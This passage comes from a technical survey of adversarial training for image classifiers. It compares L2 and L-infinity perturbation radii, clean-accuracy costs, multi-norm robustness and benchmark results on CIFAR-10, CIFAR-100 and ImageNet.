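| 2/255 | 6.7 points | 1.35 | 172 | 1.47 | 3.04 |
| 4/255 | 11.9 points | 2.73 | 174 | 2.95 | 6.09 |
| 8/255 | 21.3 points | 5.5 (extrapolated) | 175 | 5.89 | 12.17 |

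The ratio hardly changes while the radius grows sixteenfold, so a single conversion factor works for this network and recipe. Clean accuracy falls more slowly at larger L2 radii, so linear interpolation between 1 and 3 overestimates the L2 radius that matches 2/255. The true match could be as low as 1.24. For 4/255, the range is only 2.69 to 2.73. Each accuracy also appears to come from a single training run, and chance differences of 0.2 points would change the smallest radius in the table by about 15%.

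The factor depends on the network. The L2 radius that lowers clean accuracy as much as an L-infinity radius of 4/255 is 3.17 with ResNet-18, 2.73 with ResNet-50 and 2.54 with the wide network. Training at an L2 radius of 3 therefore lowers clean accuracy less than training at 4/255 on ResNet-18, and more on the other two. From the smallest network to the widest, the loss in clean accuracy falls from 17.3 to 8.6 points for L-infinity training at 4/255, but only from 16.7 to 10.1 for L2 training at 3.

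### A second set of networks

MadryLab's *robustness* library, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues released in 2019, includes ResNet-50 networks for both data sets. The last column below gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at the radius used in training.

| Data set | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.3% | |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.25 | 92.8% | 81.2% |
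| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 1 | 81.6% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet | None | 76.1% | |
| ImageNet | L2, 3 | 57.9% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.4% | 33.4% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 8/255 | 47.9% | 19.5% |

On CIFAR-10, interpolation gives an L2 radius of 0.71 as the one that lowers clean accuracy as much as L-infinity training at 8/255. This estimate is less certain than the ImageNet figures, because clean accuracy falls much faster between L2 radii of 0.5 and 1 than below 0.5. If accuracy kept falling at the slower rate for some distance past 0.5, the matching radius could be as high as 0.99. Araujo and colleagues found equal drops at 0.83, which is between the two estimates.

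On ImageNet, clean accuracy depends strongly on the training recipe. At an L2 radius of 3, the library's ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 57.9%, while the ResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues has 62.8%. That five-point difference is larger than the difference between L-infinity training at 4/255 and L2 training at 3 in either set of networks. MadryLab used the settings for normal training without tuning them, and expected tuning to raise robust accuracy by a few points. Interpolating between the library's normal network and its only L2 network gives roughly 2.3 as the L2 radius that lowers clean accuracy as much as an L-infinity radius of 4/255.

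### Which conversion predicts the cost

The table compares the equal-cost radii with the conversions from the earlier sections. The ImageNet column uses the ResNet-50 networks of Salman and colleagues.

| Conversion | L2 radius for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | L2 radius for 4/255 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Equal clean-accuracy cost | 0.71 | 2.73 |
| Equal volume | 0.84 | 2.95 |
| Exchange rate measured on adversarially trained networks | 0.94 to 1.16 | about 2.0 |
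| Exchange rate for a Gaussian gradient | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Corner distance ε√d | 1.74 | 6.09 |

Matching the volumes of the L-infinity and L2 balls gives the closest estimate of the L2 radius that lowers clean accuracy as much as L-infinity training does. This estimate is 19% too high on CIFAR-10 and 8% too high on ImageNet. On both datasets, the corner distance is more than twice the correct radius, and the Gaussian exchange rate gives nearly twice the correct radius. The measured exchange rates give a radius that is too high on CIFAR-10 and too low on ImageNet, but the ImageNet rate comes from a ConvNeXt with a much longer training recipe, so it may not apply to a ResNet-50.

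The equal-volume rule probably works by coincidence, because nothing in adversarial training depends on the volume of the ball. The rule gives an L2 radius of 0.484·ε√d. For Salman and colleagues' three networks, the L2 radii that reduce clean accuracy as much as L-infinity training does are between 0.41 and 0.55 times ε√d, so any constant in the middle of that range would have worked as well. The rule is least accurate on the library's ImageNet networks, where its radius is about 30% too high.

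The exchange rate has a better theoretical basis because it reflects the first-order penalty in adversarial training. But it compares two attacks on one network, while a comparison of clean accuracy involves two networks trained differently. Two attacks that damage one network equally may therefore reduce clean accuracy by different amounts when used in training.

If we match L-infinity and L2 radii by how much they lower clean accuracy, we also can't tell which norm is easier, because we have made the drops equal by construction. We need a separate measure of how demanding each radius is, and the answer depends on the measure we choose. In the library's CIFAR-10 networks, L2 robust accuracy equals the L-infinity network's 53.3% at a radius of about 0.98. Interpolated clean accuracy at that radius is 82%, compared with 87% for the L-infinity network, so by this measure L2 training lowers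 clean accuracy more.

### The higher clean accuracy in RobustBench's L2 table

As of May 2026, the tables of Croce and colleagues list 13 pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that share a paper, an architecture and, judging by their labels, the same extra data. In each pair, one network is ranked at 8/255 in L-infinity and the other at 0.5 in L2. The L2 network always has higher clean accuracy, by 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points (median 3.7). The examples below are the ResNet-50 pair from MadryLab's library and four pairs of Wide ResNet-70-16 networks from three papers: *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023).

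| Recipe | Clean, L-infinity | Clean, L2 | Difference | Robust, L-infinity | Robust, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Diffusion Models* | 93.3% | 95.5% | 2.3 | 70.7% | 85.0% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation*, extra data | 92.2% | 95.7% | 3.5 | 66.6% | 82.3% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, extra data | 91.1% | 94.7% | 3.6 | 65.9% | 80.5% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, no extra data | 85.3% | 90.9% | 5.6 | 57.1% | 74.5% |
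| MadryLab, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 90.8% | 3.8 | 49.3% | 69.2% |

An L2 radius of 0.5 is easier to defend against than an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested a ResNet-18 trained only against L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy was 48.1% under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, the radius used in training, and 59.8% under L2 attacks at 0.5.

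We can estimate how much of the gap comes from the less demanding L2 budget by using the MadryLab pair, which has a typical gap of 3.8 points and was released with networks at other L2 radii. Raising the L2 radius from 0.5 to the equal-volume 0.84 lowers the interpolated clean accuracy to 84.6%, 2.5 points below the L-infinity network. If accuracy instead kept falling at the slower rate measured below 0.5, it would be 88.2% at 0.84, and L2 would still lead by 1.2 points. At 0.94, the lower of the two radii that do equal damage, L2 would lead by at most 0.4 points. The less demanding budget therefore explains at least two thirds of the gap, and probably all of it, since Araujo and colleagues found no gap at 0.83.

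This estimate applies only loosely to the other pairs, because nobody has published their clean accuracy at other radii. The tables also don't show how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. The normally trained network they list has a clean accuracy of 94.8%, less than the 95.5% of the leading L2 network, which had generated images as extra training data. Measuring this drop fairly would require a normally trained network with the same architecture and data.

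Entries may also be trained at a different radius from the one used in the test, and clean accuracy depends on the training radius. In MadryLab's library, the CIFAR-10 network trained at an L2 radius of 0.5 is slightly more accurate under attacks of 0.25 than the network trained at 0.25 (82.3% versus 81.2%), but its clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower. On ImageNet, training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 14.5 points and doesn't improve accuracy under attacks of 4/255.

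### Whether one boundary can be best in both norms

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that robustness in one norm generally doesn't bring robustness in the other, which makes the choice of norm more important. They were replying to Schott and colleagues, who had said that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues "overfits" to L-infinity because its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks. In their view, the network did what it was trained to do, and the most robust decision boundary is different for each norm. They add that Schott and colleagues' own model kept 80% accuracy under L2 attacks but only 8% under L-infinity attacks.

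Their proof uses two classes on concentric spheres with radii r₁ and r₂. The boundary that lies equally far from both classes in L2 is the sphere halfway between them. To find a point on the corresponding L-infinity boundary, they place a cube against the pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its far corners touch the outer sphere. Half the cube's side, Δ, then satisfies

(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²

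The centre of the cube lies on the boundary, and its L2 distance from the inner sphere is Δ, which shrinks as 1/√d. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in the dimension of CIFAR-10, Δ is 0.014, while the sphere halfway between them is 0.15 from both classes. A classifier that learns the L-infinity boundary can therefore be ten times less robust in L2.

The halfway sphere is optimally robust in both L2 and L-infinity, so this example doesn't show the paper's conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. The paper defines a boundary's robustness as its smallest distance from the data. An L-infinity distance is at least the L2 distance divided by √d, so the halfway sphere is at least 0.15/√d from both classes in L-infinity. No boundary can do better, because the two classes' spheres come within 0.3/√d of each other along the diagonals. However, L-infinity training alone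 does not favor the halfway sphere.

Tramèr and Boneh use the toy problem with one reliable feature and many weak ones to prove that robustness to L-infinity attacks can conflict with robustness to L1 attacks. An L-infinity attack with a radius of 2η can reverse the weak features, and an attack with a budget of 2 in the L1 norm (the sum of all absolute changes) can reverse the reliable one. The L-infinity attack on one class then produces the same inputs as the L1 attack on the other, so any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time. Reversing a single feature takes the same budget in L2 as in L1, so the proof also covers an L2 radius of 2.

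### Training one network for several norms

Tramèr and Boneh also measured the conflict on MNIST, with radii of 0.3 in L-infinity, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. They trained two of their networks on all three attacks, one using every attack on each image and the other using only the most damaging one. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

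| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All attacks | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Most damaging attack | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

If defending against one type of attack didn't conflict with defending against the others, one network could in principle reach 71.8% in the last column, the lowest of the three scores that specialised networks achieve against their own attacks. The best network fell 19 points short but lost less than two points of clean accuracy relative to the specialised ones. Part of the shortfall comes from a failure of the training method. The networks learned filters that ignore any pixel below a threshold, which stops L-infinity attacks but also removes the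 gradient that gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks need. The networks therefore appeared robust to those attacks during training but remained vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients.

On CIFAR-10 they paired L-infinity at 4/255 with L1 at 2,000/255 and left out L2. Training on the more damaging attack gave 91.2% clean accuracy, between the 92.0% and 90.8% of the two specialised networks. Union accuracy was 61.1%, when they could hope for at most 66.2%. Here too, adding the second norm reduced robust accuracy but had almost no effect on clean accuracy. Araujo and colleagues' mixed training lowered clean accuracy by a further five points, but at nearly twice the L-infinity radius. They say it improved robustness to both attacks over training in one norm. Their table doesn't support this for L-infinity, where mixed training gave 37% and 40% and L-infinity training gave 43%.

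Croce and Hein showed that brief extra training can extend an existing network's robustness to other norms. They trained the ResNet-18 from 8/255 training for three more epochs, alternating between L-infinity attacks and L1 attacks with a radius of 12. Union accuracy over L-infinity, L1 and L2 rose from 7.7% to 42.2%, while clean accuracy fell by one percentage point and accuracy under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 fell by about four. Accuracy under L2 attacks of 0.5 rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, even though the extra training included no L2 attacks.

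A linear classifier shows why. Let m be the absolute score of an image and w the weights. Withstanding ε in L-infinity requires m/‖w‖₁ to be at least ε, and withstanding a radius of ε₁ in L1 requires m divided by the largest absolute weight to be at least ε₁. The squared L2 norm of w is never more than its L1 norm times its largest absolute weight, so the L2 distance to the boundary is at least

√(ε · ε₁) = √(8/255 × 12) ≈ 0.61

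At the usual radii, the L2 requirement of 0.5 therefore adds nothing for a linear classifier that already meets the L-infinity and L1 requirements. Croce and Hein expect this to hold approximately for neural networks, and their results agree. Union accuracy at these radii thus mostly measures the conflict between L-infinity and L1, and gives little information about how much accuracy is lost by adding L2.

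Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, also choose L-infinity and L1, but for a different reason. They select the two balls with the largest volumes, on the grounds that these give the attacker the most room. But the volume of an L1 ball is (2ε₁)^d/d!, and with a radius of 12 in 3,072 dimensions this is about 10^750 times smaller than the volume of the L2 ball of radius 0.5, so their rule would select L-infinity and L2. The choice of L1 is still sensible, for the reason that Croce and Hein give.

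The method trains on the more damaging of the two attacks. For images the network classifies correctly under one of the attacks, it adds a penalty when the network's outputs under the two differ. To protect clean accuracy, it also mixes in the parts of normal training updates that agree with the adversarial ones. A ResNet-18 trained this way from scratch reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% union accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning robust networks gave union accuracies of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

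*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method, and reports the best union accuracy so far at two other sets of radii. Both sets keep the L1 radius at 12. The first combines it with 2/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and the second with 8/255 and 1.5. By the linear argument, robustness at the L1 and L-infinity radii already implies L2 robustness up to 0.31 in the first set and 0.61 in the second. The L2 radii are well above these values, so the L2 limit adds a requirement in both sets. In the first set the L-infinity limit adds nothing, because the corners of the 2/255 cube are only 0.43 from its centre and the L2 ball contains the whole cube.

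Scores from different papers may not be comparable even at the same radii. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" to mean the average of L-infinity and L2 robust accuracy, which can be much higher than the share of images classified correctly under every attack. For Croce and Hein's fine-tuned ResNet-18, the average over three norms is 53.7% and the true union accuracy is 42.2%.

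## Comparing clean-accuracy costs between CIFAR-10, ImageNet and larger images

At the customary L-infinity radii, adversarially trained networks have much higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Normally trained networks also score lower on ImageNet, so the gap can't simply be attributed to ImageNet images having 49 times as many values. Comparing how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy requires a normally trained baseline for each data set.

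### One architecture on four data sets

Singh and colleagues come closest to testing one architecture on several data sets. On ImageNet, their ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem has a clean accuracy of 82.6% after normal training. Adversarial training lowers this by 6.7 points, to 75.9%, at 4/255, the customary ImageNet radius, and by 10.9 points, to 71.7%, at 8/255, the customary CIFAR-10 radius. The two adversarial runs also had different training schedules. The 4/255 network trained for 250 epochs, while the 8/255 network trained for 50 epochs at 4/255, which left it at 75.3%, and then 25 more at 8/255.

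They then fine-tuned the 8/255 network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (32-by-32 images in 100 classes) and Flowers-102 (224-by-224 images of 102 kinds of flower), again with attacks of 8/255. They report no normally trained versions for these data sets, so the baselines come from other sources. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects published accuracies of normally trained networks. For each CIFAR data set, the table uses two of these: the accuracy of a Wide ResNet-28-10 and the highest accuracy on the leaderboard Bunzel used.

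| Data set | Radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Normally trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 82.6% (same architecture) |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 71.7% | 33.2% | 82.6% (same architecture) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 58.2% | 96.0% (Wide ResNet) to 99.5% (best) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 74.8% | 34.2% | 80.8% (Wide ResNet) to 96.1% (best) |
| Flowers-102 | 8/255 | 84.0% | 54.8% | None |

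A normally trained ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet would probably score higher than a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR images, but no higher than the best published network. If so, the drop in clean accuracy at 8/255 is about 2.5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and about 6 to 21 points on CIFAR-100. The 10.9-point drop on ImageNet is above the CIFAR-10 range but well within the CIFAR-100 range.

Without a baseline, we can't tell from the 84.0% on Flowers-102 how much clean accuracy was lost. CIFAR-100 has almost the same number of classes, and although the flower images have 49 times as many values, clean accuracy on them is 9 points higher and robust accuracy is 21 points higher. This may be because flowers are easier to recognise, in which case the task matters more here than the input dimension.

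### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images both have 3,072 values, so dimension can't explain why the drop in clean accuracy differs between them at the same radius. Pang, Lin and colleagues trained the same architecture on both datasets for *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), adding a million generated images each time. RobustBench lists their Wide ResNet-28-10 with 88.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 63.7% on CIFAR-100. The normally trained baselines reach 96.0% and 80.8%, so the drops are 7.4 and 17.1 points.

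At least two things could explain the extra ten points. CIFAR-100 divides the same number of training images among ten times as many classes, which leaves 500 per class instead of 5,000. Its classes are also more alike, so the nearest wrong class is closer. Five are kinds of tree, for example, and an attacker only has to push an image of a maple as far as the oak class.

In MadryLab's library, training a ResNet-50 at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 28 on ImageNet. Dimension may contribute to this gap, but ImageNet also has a thousand classes, over a hundred of them dog breeds, and CIFAR-100 shows a gap of ten points with no change in dimension. The library's figures alone are therefore weak evidence that dimension contributes. Experiments that vary resolution on the same pictures are better evidence, and they found little or no extra loss of clean accuracy at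 a fixed L-infinity radius.

### Points, shares and error rates

So far, the cost has been the number of percentage points lost. Two other measures are also reasonable, and they can rank data sets differently. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10:

- The network loses 96.0 − 88.6 = 7.4 points, so it makes 7.4 more mistakes per hundred clean images.
- It loses 7.4/96.0 = 7.7% of its accuracy, which is the share of its correct answers that it gives up.
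- Its error rate rises from 4.0% to 11.4%, so it makes 2.8 times as many mistakes.

The table gives all three measures for training at 8/255.

| Network and data set | Clean accuracy, normal | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 88.6% | 7.4 | 7.7% | 2.8 times |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 63.7% | 17.1 | 21.2% | 1.9 times |
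| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 | 8.7% | 2.8 times |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 47.9% | 28.2 | 37.1% | 2.2 times |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 82.6% | 71.7% | 10.9 | 13.2% | 1.6 times |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy least on CIFAR-10, whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy, but it increases the error rate there by the largest factor. This holds for both the Wide ResNet and the ResNet-50. The error rate can grow by a much larger factor on an easy data set because it starts lower. A CIFAR-10 network with 4% errors would make 22 times as many if it guessed at random, while an ImageNet network with 17.4% errors would make fewer than six times as many.

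The relative increase in error rate is also very sensitive to the choice of baseline when accuracy is near 100%. The ConvNeXt-B that Singh and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has an error rate of 6.5%, which is 1.6 times that of the Wide ResNet baseline but 13 times that of the best published network. The drop in accuracy is 2.5 percentage points against the first baseline and 6 against the second. Percentage points are therefore the safer default, as long as the baseline appears next to them. Someone replacing a system that rarely makes mistakes may still care more about the relative increase in errors.

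### Averages over published networks

Bunzel calculated the clean-accuracy gap for all 186 networks on four RobustBench lists. He compared each network with the best published one and, where he could, with a normally trained network of the same architecture. If nobody had published a result for normal training on that architecture, he used a related architecture instead.

| List | Networks | Average gap to the best network | Average gap, same or related architecture | Average gap, same architecture only |
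|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 points | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 networks) |

With the architecture matched, the average drop in clean accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 is close to the average on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the drop is largest on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the individual comparisons, but the averages are not fully reliable because several of the baselines and networks behind them are unsuitable.

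Bunzel's average drop in clean accuracy for CIFAR-100 is too high when it includes baselines from related architectures. He lists one CIFAR-100 network with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, his figure for a Wide ResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. A Wide ResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the real gap for this network is probably closer to six points. The average for exact architecture matches avoids this error but covers only ten networks.

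Five of the 98 networks on the CIFAR-10 list are also not robust, with a best known robust accuracy below 8%. The smallest gap among the exact matches, 2.18 points, is for a ResNet-18 with 90.84% clean accuracy and, according to RobustBench, 1.35% robust accuracy. A network that gains no robustness can easily keep its clean accuracy, so these entries make the average loss of clean accuracy look smaller.

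A robust network can even have higher clean accuracy than a standard one when the two architectures are related but not identical. Bunzel compares a Wide ResNet-70-16 trained for L2 robustness with the smaller Wide ResNet-40-8, and the robust network's clean accuracy is 0.17 points higher. Its larger size probably explains the difference, and its training data may also contribute.

The comparison with the best published network has a different weakness. Bunzel reports the same best ImageNet accuracy, 91.0%, whether or not he excludes networks with extra training data, even though Google trained the network that reached it, CoCa, on billions of images from outside ImageNet. He used a leaderboard label to identify extra data, which he warns may be imperfect.

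### Training data

More training data can change clean accuracy at a fixed radius by as much as adversarial training itself does. RobustBench lists several Wide ResNet-70-16 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Generated images added | Source | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *Uncovering the Limits* | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million | *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 88.5% | 64.2% |
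| 100 million | *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million | *Better Diffusion Models* | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Clean accuracy rises by eight points from the top row to the bottom one. The number of images can't be the only cause, since 50 million images from a newer generator helped more than 100 million older ones did. The recipes also differ in other ways. The result of comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet therefore depends on which row represents CIFAR-10.

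Some generated images may also closely resemble the test images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test images that benefited most from generated data were those with the most similar generated counterparts. Training on only the most similar 1% of the generated images could give about as much robustness as training on the full set. Part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 may therefore not carry over to new photographs, in which case the loss of clean accuracy calculated from the benchmark would be too low.

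### Pre-training, architecture and the training attack

On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem from 64.2% to 69.1% at 4/255 by starting from a normally trained network instead of random weights. Heavy data augmentation left clean accuracy unchanged, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised it to 72.7%, a total gain of 8.5 points with the same images, norm and radius. Starting from a network also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of about 13 million images, brought almost no further benefit.

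Their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks also benefit from ImageNet because they started as robust ImageNet networks, unlike a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR images. The drop in clean accuracy at 8/255 should therefore be measured against a normal network with the same pre-training, but that baseline is missing for these data sets.

Architecture affects clean accuracy even when robust accuracy is similar. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B has 74.8% clean and 34.2% robust accuracy. XCiT-L, a vision transformer from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), has 70.8% and 35.1%. Changing only the algorithm that generates the training attacks can also shift clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with two steps of PGD and with two steps of APGD, a version that adjusts its step size automatically. PGD, the weaker attack, gave 72.8% clean and 45.4%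 robust accuracy, while APGD gave 71.0% and 46.5%.

On ImageNet, adversarial training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 28.2 points with MadryLab's older ResNet-50 recipe and by 10.9 points with the newer ConvNeXt-B recipe. This 17-point difference is almost as large as the 20-point difference between the ResNet-50's drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Scale

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, separated some of the effects of model size, data and training time on ImageNet. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, in two stages. Most of the training used small images and a low-compute attack of one or two steps. The second stage was much shorter and used 224-by-224 images and a three-step attack.

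Some of their training data were web images with captions instead of class labels. On these images, they trained the image network to match the output of a frozen CLIP text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of numbers. The same encoder can turn class names into a classifier.

In the table, robust accuracy is measured with 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, and training compute is relative to the first row.

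| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Training compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1 | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3.4 | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 11 | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k, longer training | 13 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
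| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 53 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Without more data, the larger ViT-H had higher clean accuracy than ViT-L but was slightly less robust. With ImageNet-21k added, ViT-H did better on both measures. More varied data also helped ViT-L when training length stayed the same.

Clean accuracy rises by ten points over the table, but the clean-accuracy cost may not fall by as much, because normally trained networks also improve with more parameters and data. Wang and colleagues give no normally trained counterparts for comparison. The last network has higher clean accuracy than the normally trained ConvNeXt-B, at 82.6%, so ConvNeXt-B is too weak a baseline for it and would give a negative cost.

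### The most robust networks in 2025 and 2026

On CIFAR-10, the leading network at 8/255 is the Wide ResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It was trained with 300 million generated images and has 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. A variant called MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.1%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the Wide ResNet-94-16 first in the ranking.

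The top ImageNet network on the RobustBench list in Bunzel's survey is a MeanSparse version of Swin-L, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. Wang and colleagues' largest network, a ViT-g/14 with a billion parameters, did much better, with 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher robust accuracy of 71.54% on ImageNet, but its abstract gives neither the radius nor the clean accuracy, so this figure can't be used to compare losses in clean accuracy.

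| Data set and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best normally trained network | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide ResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 5.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 96.1% | 20.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.0% | 7.1 points |

These differences in clean accuracy have little relation to image size. The ImageNet network's inputs have over a hundred times as many values as a CIFAR-100 image, but its gap to the best normal network is a third as large. Its radius is half as large, and it had far more training data. The differences don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the normally trained networks also differ in architecture and training data.

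It is hard to estimate even roughly how much clean accuracy the CIFAR-10 leader loses, because nobody has published the accuracy of a normally trained Wide ResNet-94-16, according to Bunzel. A normally trained Wide ResNet-28-10 has 96.0% accuracy in the paper that introduced it and 94.8% on RobustBench, which would put the loss at 2.3 or 1.1 points. Both figures are probably too low, since a larger network trained normally with 300 million extra images should do better than either baseline.

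### Robust image encoders with 336-pixel inputs

Wang and colleagues gave their two largest networks a final stage of adversarial training at 336 by 336 pixels, where an image has 338,688 values. For ViT-H/14, clean accuracy rose from 83.3% to 83.9%. Robust accuracy was 68.2% under PGD before this stage and 69.8% under AutoAttack, normally the stronger test, after it. More than doubling the number of values therefore didn't lower clean or robust accuracy at 4/255. This is evidence against a large penalty for resolution, but it doesn't isolate the effect of resolution because the extra training may have helped.

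Their L2 results show why image resolution during the attack matters. They list the same ConvNeXt-L from Singh and colleagues at two test resolutions, both with an L2 radius of 2.

| Network | Test resolution | RMS change at L2 radius 2 | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 4/255 | Robust accuracy, L2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 224 | 1.3/255 | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 336 | 0.9/255 | 59.4% | 56.2% |
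| ViT-H/14 | 336 | 0.9/255 | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 336 | 0.9/255 | 71.0% | 70.4% |

Increasing ConvNeXt-L's input resolution to 336 pixels raised its accuracy by 1.7 points under the L-infinity attack and by 9.2 points under the L2 attack. Much of the L2 gain probably comes from a weaker attack, because a radius of 2 allows a third less RMS change at 336 pixels than at 224. Keeping the RMS change constant would require a radius of 3. When Singh and colleagues scaled the radius this way for other networks, L2 robustness improved only marginally.

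Wang and colleagues report that ViT-g/14 improves on the previous best L2 result by 14.2 points. They compare it with ConvNeXt-L at 336 pixels, so a difference in resolution doesn't inflate the gain. Against ConvNeXt-L at 224 pixels, the lead would have been 23.4 points.

### One certified radius for two image sizes

Certified L2 radii raise the same problem. Besides randomized smoothing, one way to certify a radius is to limit how quickly the network's scores can change. If the gap between the top score and each other score changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance, and for a given image each gap is at least m, then no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the label. Researchers have reported certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

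| | CIFAR-10, 32 by 32 | ImageNet, 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 radius | 36/255 | 36/255 |
| RMS change | 0.65/255 | 0.09/255 |
| Values the attacker can change by 1/255 | 1,296 (42%) | 1,296 (0.9%) |
| L2 radius with the same RMS change as 36/255 on CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 252/255 |

An ImageNet certificate at 36/255 allows a seventh of the RMS change that the same certificate allows on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet radius would have to be almost 1 to match it. Neither certificate covers a change of one 8-bit step (1/255) to every value, because that perturbation has an L2 norm of 55/255 on CIFAR-10 and 388/255 on ImageNet.

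By the averaging argument, a radius of 252/255 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images is exactly as hard to certify as 36/255 at the original size. Comparing the data sets at the same radius can therefore make ImageNet look easier. With randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 43% of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes.

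Training for L-infinity certificates at the usual radius lowers clean accuracy much more. The only network that RobustBench marks as verifiably robust on its CIFAR-10 list has a clean accuracy of 44.7% and a provable robust accuracy of 32.2% at 8/255. The network has only five layers, and its small size may account for some of the loss.

### What to report

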